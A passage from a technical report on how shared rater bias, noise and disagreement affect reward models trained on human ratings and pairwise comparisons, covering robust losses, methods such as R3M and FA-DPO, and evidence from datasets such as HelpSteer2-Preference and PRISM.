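Ratings from 1 to 5 cannot have exactly normal errors, since they take only five values and any error in rating a response that deserves a 5 must be downwards. Suppose raters form opinions that are normally distributed around the true quality with a standard deviation of 1, then report the nearest score on the scale. A response of quality 3 averages 3, one of quality 4 averages 3.93, and one of quality 5 averages 4.62. The responses stay in the right order, but the gap between the top two shrinks from 1 point to 0.69. The rating scale, not the raters' opinions, causes this small shared bias.

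Careless raters compress the scale too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies labels that grade how strongly a rater prefers one response to another, and simulates raters who pick a level at random. On a 1-to-5 quality scale, a rater who picks at random averages 3. If a fifth of ratings come from such raters, a response of quality 5 averages 4.6 and one of quality 1 averages 1.4, again without changing the order.

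Carelessness can change how responses rank when the share of careless raters differs between responses. If 60% of raters skim a long response of quality 5 and pick a rating at random, it averages 3.8. A short response of quality 4 with 10% careless raters averages 3.9 and ranks higher.

The same paper simulates "systematic" noise by moving labels one level up or down with equal probability. Away from the ends of the scale, these shifts average to zero, so they are random noise as this report uses the term, and robustness to them is not evidence of robustness to a shared bias.

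### Mean, median and the estimators between them

Absolute error uses the size of the gap between prediction and rating instead of its square. A slight increase in the prediction moves it away from every rating below it and toward every rating above it. The total error is therefore lowest at the median, where half the ratings lie on each side.

Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, treats small errors as squared error does and large ones as absolute error does. For an error $e$ and a threshold $k$ it is

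$$H_k(e)=\begin{cases} e^2/2 & \text{if } |e|\le k\\ k|e|-k^2/2 & \text{if } |e|>k\end{cases}$$

A rating's influence on the fit, which is the slope of the loss, grows with the size of its error until it reaches $k$, then stays at $k$. A trimmed mean also limits the influence of extreme ratings, by dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest and averaging the rest.

All of these estimate the centre of the distribution when errors are symmetric, but they estimate different values when errors are skewed. Suppose ten people rate an answer containing a false date. Seven miss the mistake and give 80 out of 100, while three notice it and give 20.

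| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 62 |
| Trimmed mean (two highest and two lowest dropped) | 70 |
| Huber estimate with $k=10$ | 75.7 |
| Median | 80 |

Any move from the mean towards the median makes the estimate worse if the three raters are right and the answer deserves 20, but better if they were clicking carelessly and it deserves 80. The ten ratings are identical in both cases, so no loss function can distinguish them.

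The difference between mean and median matters for a reward model only when it varies across responses. It usually does, because only some answers contain mistakes that few people catch. Suppose a second answer is plain but correct, and all ten raters give it 70. A model trained with squared error would rank it above the answer with the false date, while a model trained with absolute error would rank it below.

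### Contamination and the majority

Robust statistics usually describes bad data with Huber's contamination model. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and the remaining share $\varepsilon$ can be anything. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) uses the model to estimate an average reward when each sample has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of corruption, and its remedy is a form of trimming. For a closely related trimmed mean, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) bounds the error, with high probability, by a constant times

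$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{M}}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of samples, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is a somewhat inflated version of the contaminated share. More samples shrink the second term but not the first. Both papers are about rewards in reinforcement learning, not human ratings, but contamination can also cause an error in the median of a set of ratings that more data can't remove. With unlimited ratings and normal errors, contamination on one side can move the median by up to 0.14 standard deviations if $\varepsilon$ is 10%, 0.32 if it is 20%, and 0.97 if it is 40%.

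The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far. For the mean it is effectively zero, since one extreme value among a million is enough. For the median it is one half, and no reasonable estimator of a typical rating does better. When most ratings are bad, there must be some reason outside the ratings to base the estimate on the minority.

Robust statistics are therefore poorly suited to handling shared bias. For example, ten raters might judge quality perfectly, except that some of them add 1 point to a long response.

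| Raters who add 1 point | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5, by the usual midpoint rule |
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |

The median removes a bias shared by a minority of raters but includes it in full when a majority share it. In that case, the mean still gives some weight to the three accurate raters.

Even the favourable case depends partly on leaving out noise. If every rater also has normal random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a very large pool has the same 30% share of biased raters, the median is off by 0.29 points and the mean by 0.30. Robust estimators are good at discounting ratings that are far from the rest, but a one-point bias is too small to stand out from noise of that size.

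Whether a robust loss helps depends on the share of biased ratings among ratings of the same kind of response. Biased ratings might make up only 3% of a dataset but a large majority of the ratings on prompts where the user states a mistaken opinion and the response flatters it. A loss with a breakdown point of one half gives no protection in those cases.

### Filtering by agreement

Instead of changing the loss, some developers remove raters or labels that disagree with the rest. In the ten-rater example, if three raters credit length, dropping those who differ from the majority lowers the error of the mean from 0.3 to 0. If seven do, the filter drops the three accurate raters and the error rises from 0.7 to 1, although the remaining raters agree perfectly.

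Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a reward model on all the data, keep the comparisons it is most confident about (those with the largest score differences), and train again on those. They filter this way because most datasets record one choice per pair, which is poor evidence when raters are nearly evenly split. They calculate that estimating the choice probability for an evenly split pair to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, would take 97 choices.

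To test the filter, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original human label less than half the time on the 20% of pairs with the smallest score differences, and 83% of the time on the 20% with the largest. Reward models trained on the filtered data also did better in their experiments.

That is good evidence that the filter removes pairs with unreliable labels, but weak evidence about bias, because the first reward model learned from the same raters. If most of them rate longer answers higher, pairs with a large difference in length will tend to get a large difference in score, and the filter will be more likely to keep them. GPT-4's agreement would not reveal this if GPT-4 also rates longer answers higher.

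Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate filter for ratings in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Their method matches ratings with predictions for responses of similar meaning, minimizing a combination of the distance in meaning and the gap in score. It matches only a chosen fraction of the data, so it leaves out the ratings that fit worst, namely those that contradict the consensus on similar responses. The theoretical guarantee covers only the ratings that the method keeps, and it includes a term for the errors remaining among them. If most raters overrate long answers, the inflated ratings are the consensus, so the method will tend to keep them.

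Pan and colleagues also use a tool called Cleanlab to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. They report 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. Such tools flag labels to which a trained classifier assigns low probability. A bias that most raters share makes labels easier to predict, so it would lower the estimate.

### R3M: a correction for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own error term. Their method, R3M, adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the Bradley–Terry model for comparison $i$:

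$$P(x_w \text{ beats } x_l)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x_w)-\hat r(x_l)+\delta_i\big)$$

With a free $\delta_i$ for every comparison, the model could explain every label without learning any rewards. R3M therefore charges a penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$, which keeps most of the perturbations at exactly zero. Training alternates between updating the reward model and updating the perturbations, for which there is a formula:

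$$\delta_i=\max\Big\{\log\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}-1\big)-\big(\hat r(x_w)-\hat r(x_l)\big),\;0\Big\}$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, the logarithm is 1.39. If the current model puts the labelled winner 2 points ahead, $\delta_i$ is 0 and the comparison counts as usual. If the model puts the labelled winner 2 points behind, $\delta_i$ is 3.39, which reduces the comparison's pull on the reward difference from 0.88 to 0.2. No comparison's pull can exceed $\lambda$, which makes R3M the counterpart of Huber loss for comparisons.

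The method assumes that the true perturbations are sparse: only $s$ of the $n$ comparisons have one. For a finite set of prompts and responses with $d$ unknown rewards, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated rewards is at most a constant times

$$\frac{s}{n}+\frac{d}{n}$$

The first part of the bound vanishes only if corrupted comparisons become an ever smaller share of the data. If raters favor longer responses, every comparison between responses of different lengths is affected, so $s$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound never reaches zero.

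The theorem also doesn't show that R3M improves on the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. It sets the penalty at $1/n$ in a loss that averages over the $n$ comparisons. At that level, the penalty always outweighs any gain from a nonzero perturbation, so every estimated $\delta_i$ is 0 and the two methods are identical. The theorem establishes that a few corrupted labels do limited damage to either method. Evidence for preferring R3M has to come from experiments, which use smaller penalties.

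Bukharin and colleagues tested some of these on three simulated robots, where the true reward is known. They generated preference labels from that reward, corrupted the labels in three ways, and compared the resulting policies with one trained on the true reward, whose score is set to 1. R3M had the higher average score in all but one setting, though results varied a lot between runs.

One of the corruptions resembles a shared bias, because the simulated rater gives too much weight to the end of each clip in every label. At the strongest setting, R3M raised the score of the robot HalfCheetah from 0.69 to 0.79, so capping the influence of badly fitting comparisons can help even when the errors aren't sparse. But the rater's preferences still correspond to a reward that favours late movements, and a flexible enough model could fit that reward without any perturbations.

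Another corruption reverses the labels of the clearest pairs. The reported rates imply batches of 64 pairs, so the heaviest setting reverses a quarter of each batch. At that setting, R3M did better than the ordinary fit on all three robots, scoring 0.21, 0.26 and 0.16 against 0.09, 0.21 and 0.08, but all six policies were poor.

For language, they combined R3M with DPO, trained Llama-2 7B on existing human comparisons, and used Claude 3 Sonnet to judge responses to 800 test prompts per task. With R3M, the trained model beat its starting point 64.1% of the time in dialogue and 62.1% in summarisation, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for plain DPO. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are encouraging but not large.

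Pan and colleagues flagged 39% of comparisons in Anthropic's HH data, while R3M gave nonzero perturbations to 1.2% of its dialogue comparisons, which came from the same source. Differences in method and tuning presumably explain most of the gap. Both figures count labels that conflict with a fitted model, so neither measures how far the raters as a group are from true quality.

### Losses for flipped labels

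Most other robust methods treat a bad comparison as a flipped label, meaning that the rater chose one response but the other was recorded as preferred. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the effect of random flips on ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and one model stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% flipped. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the flips increased to 50%, the point at which labels carry no information. So some reliance on length can come from training on noisy labels, even if no rater favours long answers, and a loss that handles random flips might reduce that part.

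If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, the correction is simple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO, known as rDPO:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(x_w,x_l)-\varepsilon\,L(x_l,x_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $L(x_w,x_l)$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $L(x_l,x_w)$ is the loss for the opposite label. Averaging over random flips cancels the terms for the wrong label and leaves the loss on clean labels. At a flip rate of one half, the denominator is zero and the method fails.

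Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the need to know the rate. They use losses for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ equals a constant $K$, where $z$ is the winner's lead in reward. Under random flips the average loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(-z)]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)]+\varepsilon K$$

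If less than half the labels are flipped, the reward model that minimises a symmetric loss on the noisy labels also minimises it on the clean ones. Symmetric losses recover the order of responses but not the size of the differences between them. On a synthetic task of ranking images of digits, with 40% of labels flipped, the ordinary logistic loss reached 58.3% accuracy and the best symmetric loss reached 70.8%. With 40% of labels flipped in the UltraFeedback dataset, a symmetric loss raised the language model's win rate from 55.5% to 60.7%, while rDPO reached only 55.2%, even though it was given the true flip rate.

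When most raters choose the worse response, $1-2\varepsilon$ in the equation is negative, and reducing the loss on those pairs pushes the model towards the wrong order. If 70% choose a longer but worse response, for example, the value is −0.4. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with a rater who always favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. That rater mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5 did better, so the error rate on those pairs is 100%. Their theory requires error rates that are below 50% and do not depend on the responses, and they leave noise that varies with the responses to future work.

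*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, which aims for stronger protection than R3M. R3M caps the influence of a suspicious comparison, whereas Hölder-DPO makes that influence fade to zero as the label becomes less probable under the model. The paper proves that plain DPO and four variants, including rDPO, lack this property. The proof assumes that flipped labels are a minority of the data, and the method for detecting mislabelled pairs also assumes that they are very improbable under the true preferences. When most raters give credit for length, a model that has learned to do the same assigns their labels a high probability, and the labels of raters who chose the better, shorter answer look like mistakes.

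The closest approach to a bias that depends on the response comes from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its features, such as the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference in length. If $p$ is the true probability of a preference and $\varepsilon$ the pair's flip probability, the recorded label has probability

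$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If the flip probabilities are right, training on flipped data provably leads to the same model as training on clean data. In tests on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped according to such features, FA-DPO predicted clean labels with 70.8% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO and 54.1% for the best competing method. When the estimated flip probability exceeds one half, FA-DPO learns from the opposite of the recorded label, so it can in principle correct labels that most raters got wrong on some kinds of pairs.

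But the flip probabilities are hard to learn from the labels. If 70% of raters prefer one response, the true probability could be 0.7 with no flips, 0.9 with a flip probability of 0.25, or 0.3 with every label flipped. Only restrictions on how flips may depend on features can distinguish these cases. Xu and colleagues require features that stay the same when the two responses are swapped. The model can then represent raters who make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly, but not raters who favor the longer response.

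That restriction probably explains much of the method's success in the tests. A difference in reward changes sign when the responses swap places, so a reward model cannot easily reproduce flips that depend only on unsigned features. But it can easily absorb credit for length, because $r(x)+c(x)$ is itself a reward function and fits the biased labels without any flips. Adding the signed difference in length to the features would let FA-DPO represent the bias, but then either the reward model or the flip model could account for it. Ferrara and colleagues' impossibility result implies that comparisons alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

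## Whether pairwise comparisons avoid the bias

Collecting pairwise comparisons instead of ratings corrects for lenient and severe raters, but it doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. No choice of loss removes that bias either.

### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose a rater forms an impression of each response, made up of the same parts as a rating, and picks the response with the higher one. The choice depends only on the difference:

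$$y_j(x)-y_j(x')=\big[r(x)-r(x')\big]+\big[c(x)-c(x')\big]+\big[g_j(x)-g_j(x')\big]+(\varepsilon-\varepsilon')$$

When a rater compares two responses, the rater offset $b_j$ is the same in both impressions, so it cancels. A rater who would only give scores from 3 to 5 still puts the preferred response first. But the bias that raters share cancels only if it is equal for the two responses.

Leave the personal biases $g_j$ aside for now, and let the difference in noise follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. Then

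$$P(x\text{ beats }x')=\sigma\Big(\big[r(x)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x')+c(x')\big]\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $r+c$ in place of $r$. With enough comparisons, the fit approaches $r(x)+c(x)$ plus a constant. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. Squared-error fitting also approaches $r(x)+c(x)$ when developers assign raters at random.

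For example, suppose a concise response is better than a padded one by 1 unit, but every rater gives the padded one 1.5 units of credit for length. The concise response should win 73% of comparisons, but it wins only 38%. Neither more comparisons nor a robust method such as R3M would correct this.

The three raters in the first section's table would do no better with comparisons. Their offsets of +10, −10 and 0 would no longer matter, but raters 1 and 3 would still choose the worse response, and rater 2 would see a tie.

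Cancelling the offsets still helps a lot. In the earlier example, one rater scored only long responses and another only short ones. If each had compared a long response with a short one, the apparent effect of length would have fallen from 2.5 points to the half point they share. But the offsets cancel only if the same person judges both responses. Some developers build comparisons from ratings, and if a lenient rater scored one response and a severe rater the other, the difference between their offsets affects the label.

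A developer could also show raters only pairs of responses that are equal in length, so that any credit raters give for length cancels too. But these comparisons would provide no information about the value of length, so the reward model's scores for responses of different lengths would depend on how the network happens to generalise.

### A model in which raters keep the order right

Ji and colleagues set out to explain why comparisons often work better than ratings in practice. In their alternative to the additive model, a rating is some function $h$ of the true quality and of normal noise, and what matters is its average:

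$$\tilde r=h(r,\varepsilon),\qquad \bar h(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[h(r,\varepsilon)\big]$$

The analysis assumes that the expected rating $\bar h$ rises strictly with quality and is zero when quality is zero. The noise may grow with quality and have heavy tails, but it must be symmetric around the average. The paper's example is $h(r,\varepsilon)=r^2+r^2\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$ on a scale from 0 to 1, so the expected rating is $r^2$. This is meant to represent raters with strong opinions, who mark poor work down severely.

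The first comparison is between ratings distorted in this way and unbiased choices, which follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. Ji and colleagues measure how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. With $n$ pairwise comparisons, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. With $n$ ratings and an expected rating of $r^2$, it can shrink as slowly as $1/n^{1/4}$. At that slower rate, halving the shortfall takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times.

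The slow rate comes from the flat part of the curve. A response of quality 0.1 has an expected rating of only 0.01, so telling it apart from a worthless one requires a very precise average. Above 0.5 the curve is steeper than it would be if ratings equaled true quality, so the distortion makes good responses easier to tell apart. In the worked example the noise shrinks as quality falls, which should help at the bottom of the scale. The slow rate therefore seems to depend on noise that stays large where the curve is flat.

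When the data cover only some responses well, ratings can do even worse. A standard cautious method subtracts a penalty from the average rating of any response with few ratings, and bases the penalty on the variance of the noise. Ji and colleagues construct a case where the noise has heavier tails than the penalty allows for. A poor response with one lucky rating can then rank first, and the gap between the chosen response and the best one never disappears, however many ratings are collected. The construction is extreme, with $n^2$ possible responses for $n$ ratings.

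For the second comparison, they put the same distortion into the choices:

$$P(x\text{ beats }x')=\sigma\big(\bar h(r(x))-\bar h(r(x'))\big)$$

The advantage of comparisons then disappears. For one prompt and two responses whose expected ratings lie between 0 and 1, they state that the judgments needed to find the better response satisfy

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}}<0.25\,\sigma^2$$

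where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the rating noise. By this formula, ratings need fewer judgments whenever $\sigma$ is 2 or less. The constant looks too generous. For two nearly equal responses and normal noise, a direct calculation gives a ratio of about $\sigma^2$, which moves the break-even point to $\sigma=1$. But ratings confined to a scale from 0 to 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so ratings come out ahead either way.

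This result depends on how noisy the comparisons are. When rewards range from 0 to 1, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula choose the best possible response over the worst only 73% of the time. If real raters got that choice right 99% of the time, and ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25, finding the better of two similar responses would take about a quarter fewer comparisons than ratings. But raters have to read two responses for each comparison.

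Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have a theoretical advantage largely because they are assumed to contain little bias. They think it reasonable to believe that this assumption is roughly true of people, since comparisons do well in practice. That is possible, but the evidence is indirect. Their model has a single rater, so it leaves out the fact that comparisons cancel offsets between raters. This could explain some of the same success even if comparisons had as much shared bias as ratings.

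The monotonicity condition also excludes the bias that matters most, which is raters favoring traits other than quality, such as length or assertiveness. The condition requires the expected rating to depend only on a response's true quality, so two equally good responses must get the same average rating. Adding even 0.05 to ratings for length violates it, whether or not this reverses the order of any pair. The only shared bias the condition allows is a distortion of the rating scale, $c(x)=\bar h(r(x))-r(x)$.

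A distorted scale can still affect the trained policy, even when it ranks responses correctly. For example, two responses of quality 0.9 and 0.5 might have expected ratings of 0.81 and 0.25. If the reference policy produces both equally often and the KL penalty is $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy for the true rewards produces the better response about 55 times as often as the worse one. The optimal policy for the distorted rewards produces it about 270 times as often, which gives up much more variety than the true rewards justify.

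### Raters who want different things

The personal biases $g_j(x)$ do not cancel in a comparison. When raters differ in what they value, pooling their comparisons gives a different result from averaging their ratings.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each candidate by how often voters rank it above the others.

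The proof turns on what the fit has to match. At the minimum of the loss, without regularisation, every response satisfies

$$\sum_{x'\neq x}\sigma\big(\hat r(x)-\hat r(x')\big)=\sum_{x'\neq x}P(x\text{ beats }x')$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $x$, and the right side is the number $x$ gets on average. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted wins, so a response that wins more often must get a higher reward. The equation doesn't include how strongly each rater prefers one response to another. Least squares on ratings, by contrast, recovers the average value over raters.

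Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Sixty per cent of raters value P at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value Q at 3. The other ten per cent, who all value P at 0, value Q at 1. All raters value R at 2. Raters always choose the option they value more.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |
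| Bradley–Terry reward, with R set to 0 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

P has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The Bradley–Terry fit still ranks Q first, because Q beats R so often. Adding or removing an unpopular option like R can therefore change which of the other two a reward model ranks first.

Their other example is an assistant that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. If including this information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each, it adds 3.2 points on average. But answers that include it lose 80% of their comparisons, so RLHF would teach the assistant to leave it out.

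Averaging is not obviously the better rule. It lets people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues think could be quite dangerous. It also needs a common scale, and raters who use the whole scale influence the average more than those who keep to the middle. In comparisons, everyone's choice counts the same. But people can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences to help a favourite.

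The two rules give the same result if raters' deviations from the average behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition. They give different results when raters' disagreement is concentrated on certain responses, as it is on P.

If raters always choose the response they value more, no algorithm can recover the average of their values from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone values one response at 0, while half the raters value a second response at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. If those values were instead 1 and −3, the average would be −1. The second response wins half its comparisons in both cases, so no method can tell which response is better on average. Ratings would show the difference. If each rater instead chose with Bradley–Terry noise, the second response would win 61% of comparisons in the first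 case and 39% in the second, so inconsistent choices do provide some information about how strongly raters prefer a response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite instruction, so that a model could no longer infer the instruction from the prompt. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness labels 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. None of these labels need be a mistake, but the pooled data didn't record which instruction each one followed.

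Pooling also limits what more data can do. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons. Leaving out smaller terms, they bound the gap between a reward model's loss on these data and its loss over the whole population by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}$$

Here $W$ is the variance of the loss within a rater, $B$ is the variance of the average loss between raters, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. More comparisons per rater shrink only $W/n$. If $W$ and $B$ are equal, the bound for a hundred raters making a hundred comparisons each is about seven times the bound for ten thousand raters making one each. Comparisons remove a rater's offset, but the rater's tastes still cause repeated errors, so the effective sample size is still smaller than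 the number of comparisons.

Even with unlimited raters, a single reward can't match everyone's preferences when people disagree. Barreto and colleagues point out that if 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users.

### What a choice among three adds

A developer who knew which of raters' tastes tend to occur together could better predict what a particular person wants. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether comparisons can supply that knowledge. In its model, a correlated probit, the values that a random person assigns to a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The correlations are between responses. For example, people who like one detailed answer may tend to like another. This is different from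 the intraclass correlation between raters' errors.

The chance that response $i$ beats response $k$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{kk}-2\Sigma_{ik}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A comparison therefore shows only the ratio of a difference in means to a spread, and many combinations of the two give the same ratio. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Three responses have four unknown quantities, once the arbitrary zero point and scale are fixed, but only three pairs. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit any set of pairwise probabilities.

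Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can reveal correlated tastes that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose three responses are equally good on average and people's opinions of each vary equally, but two are detailed and one is brief. If people's tastes for the three are independent, each is the favourite of a third of people. If tastes for the two detailed responses have a correlation of 0.8, people who like one usually like the other, so their first choices are split between the two. The brief response then wins 43% of the time and the detailed ones 29% each, even though every pairwise comparison is still 50–50.

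Best-of-three choices, combined with the pairwise probabilities they imply, give the chance of each of the six possible rankings. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these chances uniquely determine the means and covariances, first for three responses and then for any number by linking overlapping triples. They also give an efficient estimator. The amount of data it needs grows roughly as the square of the number of responses, which is close to the best possible. However, the guarantee is far from practical because it includes the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the chance of the least likely ranking. Since $\gamma$ is at most one sixth, the factor is at least about $5\times10^{18}$.

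In simulations the method does much better than that bound suggests. In a test with equal means and strong correlations, the models predicted a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. The model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The models trained on pairs, with or without correlations, were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

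The gains were small on real ratings and rankings of films, jokes and sushi. The correlated model did better with triples than with pairs, for instance 61% against 56% on one set of Netflix films, but a model without correlations also reached 61% there. The model without correlations trailed by at most about 2 percentage points on any dataset, and that gap was on sushi rankings. In these data, differences in average popularity matter more than correlations in taste.

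This also reveals an assumption in a reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response to flag disagreement. The model treats the values of the two responses in a pair as independent, and pairwise data alone cannot show whether they are. Choices among three responses could test the assumption, but they would not remove a shared bias. If all raters value longer responses more, that extra value is part of $\mu$, and estimates of $\mu$ from three-way choices still include it.

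### Ratings and comparisons on the same data

A fair experiment needs both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides. For each prompt, annotators first rated two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other attributes. They then compared the two on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. They could reject both responses but could not choose a tie. Most pairs received comparisons from three to five people.

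Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three differed widely, and the 22% for which the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, of which they used 6,766 for training. They trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which the model must give the higher score to the response designated as better. The scores are percentages. The overall score is the average of four categories, and the table includes two of them.

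| Training method | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, using only which response won | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, with strength of preference as a required margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, with each pair's loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| The same, starting from the squared-error model | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

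Squared error and the best Bradley–Terry version trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart. With about 3,000 tasks, sampling error is roughly half a point, so this is a tie. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does somewhat worse overall, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its not including how strongly people preferred the winner. Combining both kinds of data did best, and extrapolating the combined model's weights further in the direction of its training raised the score to 94.1.

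Pairwise comparisons seem to capture differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases.

The experiment is a good test of the two training methods, but it can't show whether people who only compare are less biased than people who only rate. The same annotators did both, one straight after the other, and their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences between the helpfulness ratings. Any credit they gave for length or tone probably affected both the ratings and the preferences.

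The benchmark has a similar limitation because it scores a reward model by the share of pairs the model orders the same way as the benchmark's labels. If those labels share the raters' biases, a reward model that has learned the true quality is marked wrong on every pair the bias reverses, so the benchmark cannot show which format or loss is less biased.

The source of the labels can greatly affect how reward models compare on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the subsets of the benchmark's Chat-Hard category. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other where people had supplied the labels, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had. The Skywork model's training data included judgments by GPT-4, so it may have learned to predict GPT-4's preferences as well as quality.

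In the Reasoning category, the labels depend on whether answers to mathematics and programming questions are correct, so taste affects them less. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model beat squared error by 2.1 points in this category but lost by 3.9 on Chat-Hard. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on what the labels measure, although one training run per method is weak evidence. The category also does not show how either method treats a padded answer that is no more correct than a short one. Testing that would require gold labels for pairs in which the longer or more assertive response is worse.

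## What rating data show about rater bias

Gold labels of that kind are expensive, so few studies of raters have them. Most studies compare raters with one another or look for response features that correlate with high ratings. Both designs are useful, but neither can show on its own that raters as a group are wrong.

### Repeated ratings of the same response

PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Only the person who held a conversation rated it, so PRISM alone can't show whether two people would score the same reply alike. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) collected several ratings of each reply, using 100 PRISM conversations with two replies each. They recruited raters in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. About nine people read and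 scored each reply, and about nine others heard it in a synthetic voice.

The study reports how much of the variation in ratings belongs to the responses. In the notation of this report, with ratings from different people, that share is

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r+c)}{\mathrm{Var}(r+c)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(g+\varepsilon)}$$

The reliability of a single rating from a person reading text was 0.241, with a 95% interval from 0.170 to 0.299. Averaging the ratings of nine readers raised it to 0.738. About three quarters of the variation in single ratings therefore came from differences between raters, such as personal taste, and from noise.

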